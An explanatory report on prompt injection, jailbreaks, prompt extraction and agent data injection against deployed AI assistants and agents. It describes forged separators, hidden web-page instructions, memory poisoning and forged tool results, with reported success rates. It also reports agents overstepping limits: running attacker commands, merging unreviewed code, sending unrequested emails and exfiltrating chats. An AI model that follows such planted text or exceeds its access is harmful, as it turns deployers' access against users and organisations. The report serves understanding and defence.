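# Adversarial prompt attacks on generative AI as a security threat to the industries that deploy it

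## How companies connect generative AI to their data and tools

A generative AI model is a program that produces text, images, code or actions in response to input. The most relevant kind here is the large language model, which works mainly with text. An adversarial prompt attack uses text, or other content that a model reads, to make a system act against the organisation that runs it or the people it serves. A customer might type that text into a chat window, or it might be in an email or web page that the system opens while working for somebody else. The attacker's gain depends largely on what the organisation has connected the model to. An attacker gains far less from a model that can only answer questions on a website than from one that can read the company's mail and send replies.

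During training, a language model learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text, then uses probabilities to predict which character, word or sequence of words might come next, as Alt, Ibisch and colleagues explain in *Generative AI Models* (2025), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The model works with tokens, short chunks of text (often a word or part of one) that software converts into numbers. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the end of the text, and the process repeats. A second round of training, called fine-tuning, specialises the model for particular tasks, such as following instructions.

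The company that trained the model is its developer. The organisation that uses the model in its own product or operations is the deployer, and it often rents access to the developer's model over the internet. Alt and colleagues also count anyone who configures a model for a specific chatbot as a developer. This definition has some merit, since the deployer's settings affect much of what the finished system does.

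### One request through a company assistant

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a planner at a pump manufacturer asks the company's assistant to check whether the seal supplier has changed its delivery times and, if so, to let the assembly plant know.

Before the planner typed anything, the deployer had written a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives ahead of any user input. It tells the model that it serves the firm's staff, should answer from company documents, and should not discuss salaries. It also lists the model's tools, here a document search and an email function, and briefly describes what each does and what inputs it needs.

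The application puts the planner's question after the system prompt in the model's input. It then searches the firm's files for passages that seem related to the question and adds the best matches to the input. It might find the supply contract, a meeting note and two emails from the supplier. The planner wrote none of these, and the emails came from outside the firm.

The application then checks the model's output. If the output is ordinary prose, the application displays it to the planner. If it is in the agreed format of a tool call, naming the email function, a recipient and a message, the application sends the email, using whatever access the deployer has given it. The model only produces text, which the application treats as a command. The application then adds the result, perhaps a line confirming delivery, to the model's input and runs the model again to generate a message for the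 planner saying that the job is done.

A model's context is everything it reads before it responds. By the end of this request, the context holds the system prompt, the planner's question, the contract, the note, the supplier's emails and the result of the tool call. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. Applications put markers between the parts, and developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than a retrieved email. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and the extra weight is a learned tendency that no separate software enforces. The model may therefore follow an order in the supplier's email as though the planner had given it.

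### From chatbot to agent

The pump maker's assistant combines abilities that companies have tended to add one at a time. The simplest deployment is a chatbot whose context contains the deployer's instructions, the conversation so far and perhaps a file that the user has uploaded. It can only display text. That text can still cause trouble if it reveals something the deployer wanted to keep private or makes a false promise that a customer relies on, but normally only the deployer and the user supply the chatbot's input.

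The next step is an assistant that searches company documents. In this technique, usually called retrieval-augmented generation, the application retrieves relevant passages and the model uses them to write its answer. The assistant still only produces text, but it now has access to contracts, tickets, personnel files or whatever else the deployer has indexed. Security depends heavily on whether the search runs with the permissions of the person asking or with one account that can see everything. More people also supply text to the model, because company files include CVs from job applicants, complaints from customers and emails from suppliers.

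Retrieval reached commercial products quickly. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) listed Bing Chat, Microsoft 365 Copilot and numerous ChatGPT plugins among the products announced within a few months of ChatGPT's release. Some of these searched the web as well as private files. With the user's permission, the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser could read whatever page was open, so anyone who wrote a web page could supply part of the model's context.

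An agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools. It can update a customer record, issue a refund, book a delivery or run code. It can also chain these steps, using the result of one to choose the next, and a person may not check the steps in between. Many agents have a memory, a store of notes that the application loads into later sessions, so text that enters the context once can return days later. The Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, warned that these tools "often have privileged access to systems and data", according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*. Companies want agents for that same access, because an agent that cannot open the order system can do little with orders.

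A real product can span several of these stages. A shop's chatbot that looks up an order number is already retrieving data, and if it can also cancel the order, it is an agent, even if the shop calls it a chatbot. An assistant that seems only to read may also be able to fetch web pages, and it can leak company information in the addresses it requests. The useful questions about any deployment are whose text can reach the model's context and what the application will do with the model's output.

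### Security terms and a house with a cat flap

Security specialists use "vulnerability" and "threat" more narrowly than most people do. A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could exploit, such as a back door whose latch does not catch. A threat is a person or event that could do harm through such a weakness, such as a burglar trying door handles. Either can exist without the other, so a latch can stay broken for years without a burglar coming by.

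Risk depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The same broken latch is a greater risk on a jeweller's shop than on a shed full of flowerpots. A company therefore cannot judge its risk from a list of vulnerabilities alone.

An attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can put something into a system or get something out of it. Adding such a point enlarges the attack surface even if no attacker ever uses it. For the pump maker's assistant, the surface includes the chat window, every folder that the search covers, every mailbox that feeds those folders, and the function that sends email.

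A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a less trusted source to a more trusted part of a system. An office post room is one example. Anybody can hand in a parcel, but the people upstairs open it assuming that somebody has checked it. In the pump maker's system, the supplier's email crosses one trust boundary when the mail server accepts it and another when the search copies it into the context. A firm may have guarded its mail server for twenty years without considering the second crossing.

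### How many organisations use it

Estimates of adoption vary widely, and most count something broader than the systems described above. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) draws on a nationally representative survey of whether businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share answering yes stayed between 17% and 20%. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it was 37%. The share also varies by industry, from about 14% in retail to nearly 40% in the information sector. The question covers AI of any kind in any business function, so a firm that drafts adverts with a chatbot counts the same as one whose agent pays invoices. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", so older figures are not comparable.

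*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which reports the consulting firm McKinsey's annual survey, defines agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their employer was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure was flat at 22%. Chatbots were further along, with 47% of all respondents saying their organisations were scaling them across the enterprise. Scaling agents within any single function was much less common, with 12% reporting it in IT and only 3% in manufacturing.

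These are shares of the 1,719 people who answered, not of the world's companies. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* notes that 36% of respondents work for organisations above the billion-dollar mark, a far larger share than among businesses generally. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly uses AI somewhere, compared with the Census Bureau's figure of one in five.

Firm size accounts for some of that gap. TechInformed, a technology news site, used it to explain the difference between two US estimates that the Federal Reserve had compared, one of 18% that counts every firm equally and one of 78% that weights firms by employment. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of US firms but 56.2% of employment. Firm size cannot be the whole explanation, though, because *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the Bureau's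 own survey answers by employment and gets only 32%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from who answered each survey and how the question was worded.

The working paper also found that employees sometimes use AI for work tasks at firms that have not formally adopted it. Those firms have some of the same exposure as firms that have adopted it. The most common uses of generative AI were writing, document analysis and information search, and the last two involve giving the model text that somebody else may have written.

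A survey published by the National Bureau of Economic Research in February 2026 gives a narrower figure for generative AI. It covered executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. On average, 41% of the firms used language models to generate text, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない* (2026), a Japanese news report on the study. None of these surveys shows how many deployed systems can both read outsiders' text and act on the company's behalf, which would be the most useful figure for a security analyst.

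### The first reports, 2022 and 2023

People noticed the weakness before most of these products existed. In May 2022 Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble, an AI safety company in Pittsburgh, privately reported it to OpenAI, whose GPT-3 was then the best-known language model. He called it "command injection". The same month a Twitter user publicly asked whether services built on GPT-3 were vulnerable to "a prompt-injection attack", but the term did not become common until the autumn.

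On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted a series of experiments on Twitter. He had asked GPT-3 to translate a passage into French, but the passage contained an instruction to print a taunt instead. GPT-3 printed the taunt. It did so again after he added a warning that the passage might contain tricks and that the model must ignore them.

The programmer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection" the next day, and the name lasted. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) argued that it was a security flaw and more than a curiosity, because people were already building products by adding users' text to prompts written in advance. He took the name from SQL injection, a much older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Within days, strangers publicly demonstrated the problem on a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to reply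 to posts about remote work. They got it to disclose its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president. By 16 September, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably.

Help Net Security writes that research traces prompt injection back to 2013. That date is hard to reconcile with the record from 2022 and probably refers to older work on adversarial inputs, where researchers altered images slightly to make a classifier mislabel them.

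In the 2022 cases, the attacker was the person typing. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues described attacks in which the user is innocent and the hostile text arrives in something the application retrieves. They called this indirect prompt injection. In their tests, instructions on a web page that a human visitor could not see still affected Bing Chat when it read the page. They described similar routes through emails, shared code and images. Possible results included stolen data, falsified summaries and messages that spread from one email assistant to the next. They compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's program, because whoever wrote the text may in effect be programming the application.

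The paper showed that such attacks were possible but gave much less evidence of how often they would work. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) points out that the team did most of its experiments by hand, on testbeds it had built itself. The results on Bing Chat and code-completion tools are stronger evidence than the rest because other companies had built those products and the public was already using them.

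## What counts as an adversarial prompt attack

The term "adversarial prompt attack" covers direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, jailbreaking and prompt extraction. A single message can fit two or three of these categories because they describe different features of an attack. "Direct" and "indirect" refer to how the text reaches the model, "jailbreaking" to the rules the attacker wants the model to break, and "prompt extraction" to what the attacker obtains.

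### The four main types

Direct prompt injection is input that a system's own user types to override the deployer's instructions. The deployer usually bears the harm, though customers can also suffer if the system holds their data. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of risks from the software security non-profit OWASP, gives the example of a user who gets a customer support chatbot to ignore its guidelines, search private data stores and send emails.

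In indirect prompt injection, which Greshake and colleagues demonstrated on Bing Chat, an outsider places instructions in content that the system reads while working for someone else. The attacker overrides both the deployer's rules and the user's wishes, and may harm either of them or anyone whose data the system can reach. In one OWASP scenario, a user asks for a summary of a web page, and hidden text on the page makes the model add an image link that sends the private conversation to an outside server. OWASP (2023) called the model in such cases a "confused deputy", an old security term for a program that someone with little authority tricks into misusing its greater authority.

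The line between direct and indirect attacks is not always clear. If the planner at the pump manufacturer pastes a supplier's email containing hostile text into the chat window, the user has entered that text, but it makes more sense to call the attack indirect because the planner is not the attacker. A job applicant's CV containing hostile text is similar, since the recruiter who runs it through a screening tool is the user and the applicant is an outsider.

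A jailbreak is a prompt, usually supplied by the user, that is meant to make a model break the safety rules its developer trained into it. Those rules may cover subjects that the deployer's instructions don't mention. The pump manufacturer's system prompt, for example, forbids discussing salaries but doesn't mention explosives. An employee who got the assistant to explain how to make a bomb would have broken the developer's rules but none of the manufacturer's. The people most at risk would be outside the firm, although the transcript would embarrass the firm. An employee who got the assistant to discuss salaries would have carried out a direct prompt injection but not a jailbreak.

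Prompt extraction means making a system reveal its system prompt or other hidden context, as strangers did in 2022 when they got a recruitment bot to disclose its instructions. Usually the user supplies the input, the deployer wanted the context kept confidential, and the immediate harm is small. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's guide to the latest edition of the list, explains that OWASP now treats exposure mainly as an amplifier of other attacks, since somebody who knows a system's tools and rules can aim the next injection better. The category also includes descriptions of the available tools and any policy text that the application has retrieved. If a deployer has put a password in any of this hidden context, disclosing it is itself a breach.

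### Images, audio and stored memory

An attacker can put instructions in images or audio as well as in written text. OWASP's 2025 entry covers any input the model can process, even if a person cannot see it, and in one of its scenarios an attacker embeds an instruction in an image that accompanies harmless text. The 2026 edition added audio, according to Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI agents. A supplier's photograph of a damaged seal or a recorded phone call could therefore carry an instruction into the pump manufacturer's assistant.

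A new medium adds an entry point and makes the attack harder for staff to spot, but it isn't a new type of attack. The supplier's photograph is an indirect injection, just as the supplier's email would be. The same photograph is a direct injection if an employee uploads it to get around the deployer's rules.

When an agent has stored memory, an attack can take effect in a later session. If the agent saves a note about a hostile email on Monday, that note can still influence an unrelated task on Thursday. Invicti makes the same point about the document collections that an assistant searches, because injected text stays there until somebody removes it. An investigator who looks only at the session in which the damage occurred may not find the attacker's message.

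The note in memory might also be a false statement rather than an instruction, such as a record that the finance director has approved a change to a supplier's bank details.

### False data without an instruction

In most published indirect injections, the model treats an outsider's data as an instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which the model instead treats it as trustworthy data. The agent continues with its user's task but relies on facts that the attacker has forged.

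The paper divides an agent's context into instructions (I), trusted data (T) and untrusted data (U). Trusted data comes from the software itself, such as the sender's address that a mail system attaches to a message. Untrusted data is whatever an outsider can write, such as the body of the message. The attacker can only add material (A) to the untrusted part. An ordinary instruction injection succeeds when the model's output is almost the same as if A had been among the instructions:

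Model(I, T, U + A) ≈ Model(I + A, T, U)

Agent data injection succeeds when the output is almost the same as if A had been among the trusted data:

Model(I, T, U + A) ≈ Model(I, T + A, U)

This can happen because applications pass data to the model as text, using punctuation or tags to separate fields and records. An attacker can write an email whose body imitates those separators. The mail software still processes it as one email from a stranger, but the model may read it as two, the second apparently from a colleague.

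SQL injection also uses misplaced separators, but the attacker must match the database's syntax exactly. A language model interprets format by probability, so a rough imitation of a separator can be enough. It can work even when the application has marked the characters as ordinary text, the standard precaution in conventional software.

Choi and colleagues tried three attacks on commercial and open-source agents. In the first, content that any visitor could post on a website led agents with permission to click, such as Claude in Chrome, to click on something the attacker had chosen. In the second, a comment on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, appeared to come from one of the project's maintainers, and coding agents with access to a command line ran the attacker's commands. In the third, a proposed code change contained a forged tool result, and the agent merged the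 change without reviewing the code.

The paper also reports attack success rates, the share of test attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. Across six models without added defences, these ranged from 31.3% to 43.3% for data in JSON, a common format for records, and from 33.3% to 100% for the structure of web pages. With the best existing agent defences in place, ordinary instruction injection succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts, while agent data injection succeeded in 50% in the worst case. The researchers assume that the attacker knows the target's data format. The gap is large because those defences keep outsiders' text from acting as an instruction, and agent data injection contains no instruction to block. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the flaws the team reported.

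Choi and colleagues class their attack as a kind of indirect prompt injection. The term usually refers to planted instructions, so this use stretches it, but the attack is clearly an adversarial prompt attack because text in the context makes the agent act against its user. A plain lie doesn't count, because it doesn't make the system mistake one source for another. If a supplier's email promises delivery on Tuesday when the supplier knows it will be Friday, the assistant will pass on the wrong date, as a human clerk would.

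### Neighbouring problems

Training-data poisoning is the related problem most easily confused with adversarial prompt attacks. Poisoning alters the data a model learns from, so the fault is in the model itself and appears in every product built on it. An adversarial prompt changes only the model's context. In principle, the two can be told apart by removing the suspect text and running the same request again. If the bad behaviour stops, the cause was in the context. In practice, the terms overlap. Respan reports that OWASP's 2026 entry on poisoning extends to data that an application retrieves while running, yet one of the 2025 scenarios for prompt injection involves an altered document in that kind of data. Such an incident could reasonably be classified as either. In this report, it counts as an indirect prompt injection if the altered document steers the model through its context.

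Classic adversarial examples, such as slightly altered images that fool a classifier, also leave the model unchanged. But the alteration usually means nothing in any language and results in a wrong label, whereas a prompt attack generally works through what the text says and can lead to any output the system is capable of. Some jailbreaks resemble adversarial examples. In one case listed by OWASP, an attacker adds a seemingly meaningless string of characters to a prompt and the model ignores its safety rules.

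An employee who pastes a confidential contract into a public chatbot may cause a serious leak, but has not manipulated the model. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), OWASP has a separate entry, sensitive information disclosure, for secrets that users enter by accident and that later reach other people. If an outsider later uses an injection to extract the contract, the firm has had two security failures, and fixing one would not fix the other.

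Criminals also use generative AI as a tool without attacking it. If a fraudster asks a chatbot for a polite payment reminder and sends it to a thousand strangers, the chatbot has worked as designed and the strangers are the victims. If the chatbot refuses and the fraudster finds wording that gets past the refusal, that is a jailbreak. Figures for "AI-enabled crime" include many cases where AI was only a tool, so they are a poor measure of how often people attack deployed systems.

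Finally, an agent can exceed its authority without any attacker. The planner might write "sort out the seal order" and the assistant might cancel it. OWASP calls this weakness excessive agency: the system has more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. Respan notes that the category applies regardless of why the model misbehaved. The cancelled order would look the same in the supplier's records if a hostile email had caused it. To tell the two cases apart, somebody has to check whether anyone put text in the assistant's context to cause the cancellation.

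### How the main schemes classify the attacks

OWASP has changed how it classifies jailbreaking more than once. The 2023 version of its *LLM01* entry used "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection, which it described as overwriting or revealing the system prompt. The 2025 edition, published in November 2024, made jailbreaking one form of prompt injection, in which the model disregards its safety protocols. The current edition, published on 3 August (OWASP, 2026), treats jailbreaking as a subset of direct injection, according to Respan. That leaves no obvious category for an attack in which hidden text on a web page makes a visitor's AI assistant break its safety rules.

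OWASP's definition of prompt injection also no longer requires an attacker. The 2023 wording described an attacker manipulating the model, but the 2025 wording states that both direct and indirect injections can be unintentional. The 2026 test is whether input changes the model's behaviour in ways that the application's developer did not intend, and Infosecurity Magazine notes that the input can come from a legitimate user. This makes more sense as a definition of a vulnerability, which is what OWASP calls it, than of an attack, because a weakness exists whether or not anybody exploits it. Counts of "prompt injections" under the newer wording may therefore include accidents.

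OWASP combines prompt injection and jailbreaking, but MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems from the US non-profit MITRE, lists them separately. Direct and indirect prompt injection are two branches of one technique, AML.T0051, while jailbreaking is AML.T0054. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* lists the matching ATLAS entries. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* also calls prompt injection and jailbreaking "two distinct techniques", although either can help the other succeed.

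The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) disagree about which larger family of attacks prompt injection belongs to. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's taxonomy. Slides by Vassilev list prompt injection and indirect prompt injection among the taxonomy's main classes of attack on generative AI. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* places evasion, NIST's name for attacks that cause a wrong prediction, among attacks on predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast.

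The BSI uses "evasion" much more broadly. Security Affairs' *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* lists prompt injection among the methods covered by the agency's guide to evasion attacks on language models. The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* describes the attacks as malicious instructions hidden in websites, emails or code files, which is close to the usual definition of indirect prompt injection. Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026) adds that the attacks vary by objective, mechanism, disguise, entry point, target component and the attacker's position. A German security officer who reports an evasion attack could therefore mean an email containing hidden instructions, while an American officer using the same term could mean a doctored photograph of a road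 sign.

| Question | Answer | Scheme or source |
|---|---|---|
| Is jailbreaking a kind of prompt injection? | It is another name for direct injection | OWASP, 2023 |
| | Yes, one form of it | OWASP, 2025 |
| | Yes, but only of direct injection | OWASP 2026, according to Respan |
| | No, it is a separate technique | MITRE ATLAS, as listed by OWASP; IBM |
| Does prompt injection need an attacker? | Yes | OWASP, 2023 |
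| | No | OWASP, 2025; OWASP 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine |
| Where does revealing the system prompt belong? | Under direct injection | OWASP, 2023 |
| | It can result from injection, but also has its own entry | OWASP, 2025 |
| | In a wider entry on hidden context | OWASP 2026, according to Invicti |
| What larger family does prompt injection belong to? | Attacks on generative AI, separate from evasion | NIST, according to Vassilev and CADE |
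| | Evasion attacks | BSI, according to Security Affairs |

ATLAS and IBM are right to separate jailbreaking from prompt injection, at least for the purposes of a company deciding what to do. OWASP combines them, but its own 2025 entry suggests that they need different defenses. Safeguards in the system prompt and input handling can help against prompt injection, while preventing jailbreaks takes continuing updates to the model's training. A deployer controls the system prompt and input handling, but can do little about training if it rents its model. Combining the two attacks therefore hides who has to fix the problem. The best argument for combining them is that an attacker may use the same wording for both, and a filter that looks for such wording doesn't have to distinguish which rules the attacker was targeting.

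### Three hard cases

Suppose a shop instructs its sales bot to offer no discounts, and a customer talks it into one. One customer might plead for an hour and mention a rival's lower price. Another might type a message that poses as a new instruction from the shop's management. The two differ in the authority they claim. Any customer may ask for a discount, but only the shop may change the bot's instructions, and the second customer pretended to be the shop. Harm doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the shop loses the same amount of money in both. Intent doesn't help much either, because both customers want a lower price and know they are pushing the bot to get it.

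The second message is a direct prompt injection. The first is less clear, though it would probably also count under OWASP's 2026 wording because the developer did not intend the bot to give in. But if a human sales assistant gave in after an hour of pleading, hardly anybody would call the customer an attacker. The shop made a mistake when it let a persuadable program set prices, and ordinary software that rejects any price below a fixed minimum would have stopped both customers.

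In another case, a web page includes a line asking AI tools not to copy it, and a visitor's assistant declines to summarise the page. The mechanism is very close to an indirect injection, because a stranger's text has changed what the assistant does for its user. But the owner is making a request about their own work. They may set terms for the page, though they have no authority over the visitor's software. The visitor can read the line and decide what to do, particularly if the assistant mentions it. The visitor loses that choice if the line is invisible to people and written as an order from the visitor, or if it makes the assistant return a false summary.

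In one OWASP scenario, a company puts an instruction in a job advert to identify applications written by AI. An applicant who does not know about the instruction asks a model to improve a CV, and the model's output reveals that the applicant used AI. OWASP labels this "unintentional injection". The applicant did not intend it, but the company wrote the instruction on purpose, and it made the applicant's tool work against the applicant. By the test of authority, this is an indirect prompt injection, even if the employer only wanted honest applications.

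In the last case, the pump manufacturer's purchasing department has hidden a note in its own files that requires a manager's approval for any order above €10,000. Staff never see the note, but the assistant retrieves it. The planner did not write it and may be annoyed by the result, but it is not an attack, because the firm runs the assistant and the department is entitled to set rules for purchases. If a warehouse employee with a grudge had slipped the same note into the same folder, it would have been an indirect prompt injection, even though the effect on the planner would have been the same.

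Authority therefore works better than intent or harm as the main test. It also fits agent data injection, where the attacker falsely claims the authority of a colleague or maintainer without giving any orders. Harm is more useful for judging severity, because a failed attempt is still an attack. Intent is needed to rule out accidents. For example, the assistant might obey an old memo in the pump manufacturer's files that tells staff to disregard all earlier delivery schedules, even though its author never imagined that a machine would read it.

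The test is hard to apply in practice because many deployers have never written down who may give their systems which instructions. It is also awkward to apply when the deployer misbehaves. If the pump manufacturer secretly instructed its customer chatbot to recommend the most expensive pump regardless of need, the chatbot would be acting against the customers it serves, but on instructions from the organisation entitled to give them. This is better treated as a matter for consumer protection law than as an attack on the system, since no security control would stop a company from instructing its own software.

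## Whether prompts are a new attack surface

The idea that generative AI gives attackers a new way in is almost as old as the commercial products. Barrett, Boyd and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI*, reported on a workshop held at Google in June 2023. One of their examples was ChemCrow, an agent that plans how to synthesise chemicals. They warned that such agents create a "larger attack surface" because an attacker can inject prompts anywhere in the software around them. The argument for this claim has four steps:

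1. A language model has no enforced boundary between instructions and data.
2. Companies feed it text that outsiders can write.
3. Companies give it access that those outsiders lack.
4. Outsiders therefore gain a route to that access, and ordinary security controls do not close it.

Someone could accept all four and still deny that the attack surface is new, since companies gave programs too much access long before language models existed.

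### No enforced boundary inside the model

Applications separate the parts of a model's context with markers. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much these markers affect a model's internal activity. They labelled identical passages of web text as coming from different sources, then trained a simple classifier to recover the label from that activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label.

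The researchers then took messages that real users had typed and labelled them as tool output. The classifier still gave a 76% to 88% probability that the text came from a user, and at most 20% that it came from a tool, so the wording had more influence than the label. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the success rate rose from 2% when the hostile text registered as least user-like to 70% when it registered as most user-like. The classifier tests covered four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), so larger models may behave differently.

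Models do resist many injections. In the same paper, a standard injection hidden in a web page succeeded in only 0–2% of trials against all but one of the models. But when Ye and colleagues kept the same hostile command and added forged reasoning to justify it, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70%. They think the models had merely learned to recognise familiar attacks. Training has arguably given these models an imperfect boundary, but not an enforced one, which would hold whatever the hostile text said.

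Some researchers go further and claim that perfect prevention is impossible. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof for models that convert instructions and data into the same kind of internal representation and have no enforced separation between them. The proof therefore does not apply to any future design that adds such a separation. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) has a narrower result, which covers filters that rewrite unsafe prompts and leave safe ones unchanged, but not systems that can reject a prompt. Neither result shows how often attacks would succeed in practice.

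Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) raise a different objection in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. They argue that even a clean boundary between instructions and data would not solve the problem, because agents often have to act on what outsiders write. In their example, an email asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The claim of approval is a statement of fact, not an instruction, and it may be true. An agent that ignored all such statements would not be deceived by false ones, but it would be useless for processing refunds.

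One test of this used generated pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed that company policy had already authorised the assistant to reply, while the other might say that an automatic reply would be fine. Two of Meta's filters for detecting injections scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The test is rather unfair to the filters, because they received only the email and the right response depended on what the user had authorised. But that supports the argument, since nobody could determine the right response from the email alone.

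Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude, informally, that any fixed rule strict enough to block every false claim will also block some true ones. This holds only if the agent cannot check the claims. If the refund software looked up the approval in the finance department's own records, the email's claim would not matter. Still, their objection shows that the first step of the argument is too narrow, because a model has no enforced way to establish whose authority is behind either an order or a statement of fact.

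### Why SQL injection has a fix

Suppose the pump manufacturer's website has a box where customers enter an order number, and badly written code pastes whatever they type into a database command. If a customer types a fragment of SQL, the language of those commands, the database may run it and return every customer's orders.

A parameterised query prevents SQL injection. The programmer sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the order number separately. The database treats whatever fills the gap as a value, never as part of the command. If a customer types SQL into the box, the database looks for an order with that text as its number and finds none. This protection doesn't depend on recognising hostile input, so rewording the input doesn't help an attacker.

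In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against expecting prompt injection to be mitigated in the same way as SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the agency, points out that a database engine handles commands and values differently, so engineers can enforce the distinction. A model only predicts the next token from its whole context. It has no built-in distinction of this kind, so developers add one through labels and training. David C judged that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection in the way SQL injection has been.

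Older computers had a similar problem because they mixed instructions with data in memory. In a buffer overflow, an attacker supplies data that ends up where the processor will run it as code. Engineers eventually corrected this by adding hardware that blocks code from running in some parts of memory, along with other protections. The NCSC doubts that the correction will transfer to prompts.

Another reason for doubt, given in *Generative AI Security* (Zhu, Mu and colleagues, 2024), is that people often teach a model a task by showing it a few examples, so the model has to infer its instructions from data. And parameterised queries allow only the commands that a programmer prepared in advance, so an assistant with that restriction could no longer take whatever request the planner thought of.

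For narrow tasks, though, something close to a parameterised query exists. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes agents whose privileged part receives outside information only as restricted data types, such as whole numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list, none of which can carry an instruction. The paper applies the idea to shopping, calendar and bug-fixing agents. The pump manufacturer could have one model read the supplier's email and pass on only a number of days. The supplier could still make that number wrong, but could not make the assistant email anyone. The method is much less useful when the planner wants a summary of a contract, because a summary has to be prose.

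The NCSC also draws a lesson about timing from SQL injection. Security specialists described the flaw in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when websites had come to depend on databases and most had not yet dealt with the risk. David C fears that companies are now embedding generative AI before dealing with its risks, too.

### Text that outsiders can write

Assistants that read email or search company files take in outsiders' text by design, and an attack can persist if it reaches an agent's stored memory. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, describes a case in which hostile text in a document or website planted instructions in the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

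Attacking a model can take no more than an ordinary sentence. A sceptic can answer that companies have received strangers' text, such as CVs and complaints, for decades, and that some of those files were dangerous. Zhu and colleagues mention PDF, a document format that can contain code and has helped attackers deliver malicious software. However, a dangerous PDF needs working code or a flaw in the program that opens it. A mail server also only stores and forwards a supplier's sentence, whereas an agent that reads the sentence may act on it.

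This part of the argument does not apply to a simple chatbot that reads only what its user and its deployer have written.

### Access and the confused deputy

Giving a program more authority than its users have was a known danger before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* recounts a mishap from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare let its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, write to a system directory so that it could store usage statistics there. Customers could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to overwrite that file, though the customer did not, and it wiped out the billing records.

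Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the customer, and no way to indicate which applied to a particular file. Adding more rules made things worse, because each new permission opened a hole in some program that had been secure, and each new restriction broke one that had worked. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. Under this scheme, the customer would have had to supply a capability for the billing file, which the customer didn't have.

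Like the Tymshare compiler, the pump manufacturer's assistant is open to outside influence, since it reads the supplier's text while using the company's access. But the Tymshare customer changed only a file name, and the compiler still did its normal job, whereas text in a model's context can change which task the model performs. A model with one capability for reading contracts and another for sending email could use both correctly and still send a contract to a stranger.

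This is why David C calls models "inherently confusable" and argues that deployers can reduce the risk but not remove it. Semgrep, which sells code-security tools, is more hopeful in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) that capabilities can help manage confused agents. The two positions are compatible, because capabilities limit what a confused model can reach but don't prevent the confusion.

The sceptical view is strongest here, because in many attacks the model had access it did not need. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven attacks on real products, including Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and several coding agents. Its summary lists six as breaches of least privilege, the rule that a system should have only the access its task requires, and its discussion of the ChatGPT memory attack adds a seventh. All eleven let information flow somewhere it should not have gone. Neither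 least privilege nor control of information flow was invented for AI. The researchers chose the cases, so the counts do not measure how common each failure is.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment also gives the sceptics some support, perhaps unintentionally. They told an assistant based on Meta's Llama 3.3 model only to summarise emails, but left it able to send them. It sent a reply in 54.0% of cases when the email falsely claimed authority and in 49.8% when it did not, a difference of only about four percentage points. Most of the unrequested replies came from giving an unreliable assistant a send function for a task that required only reading.

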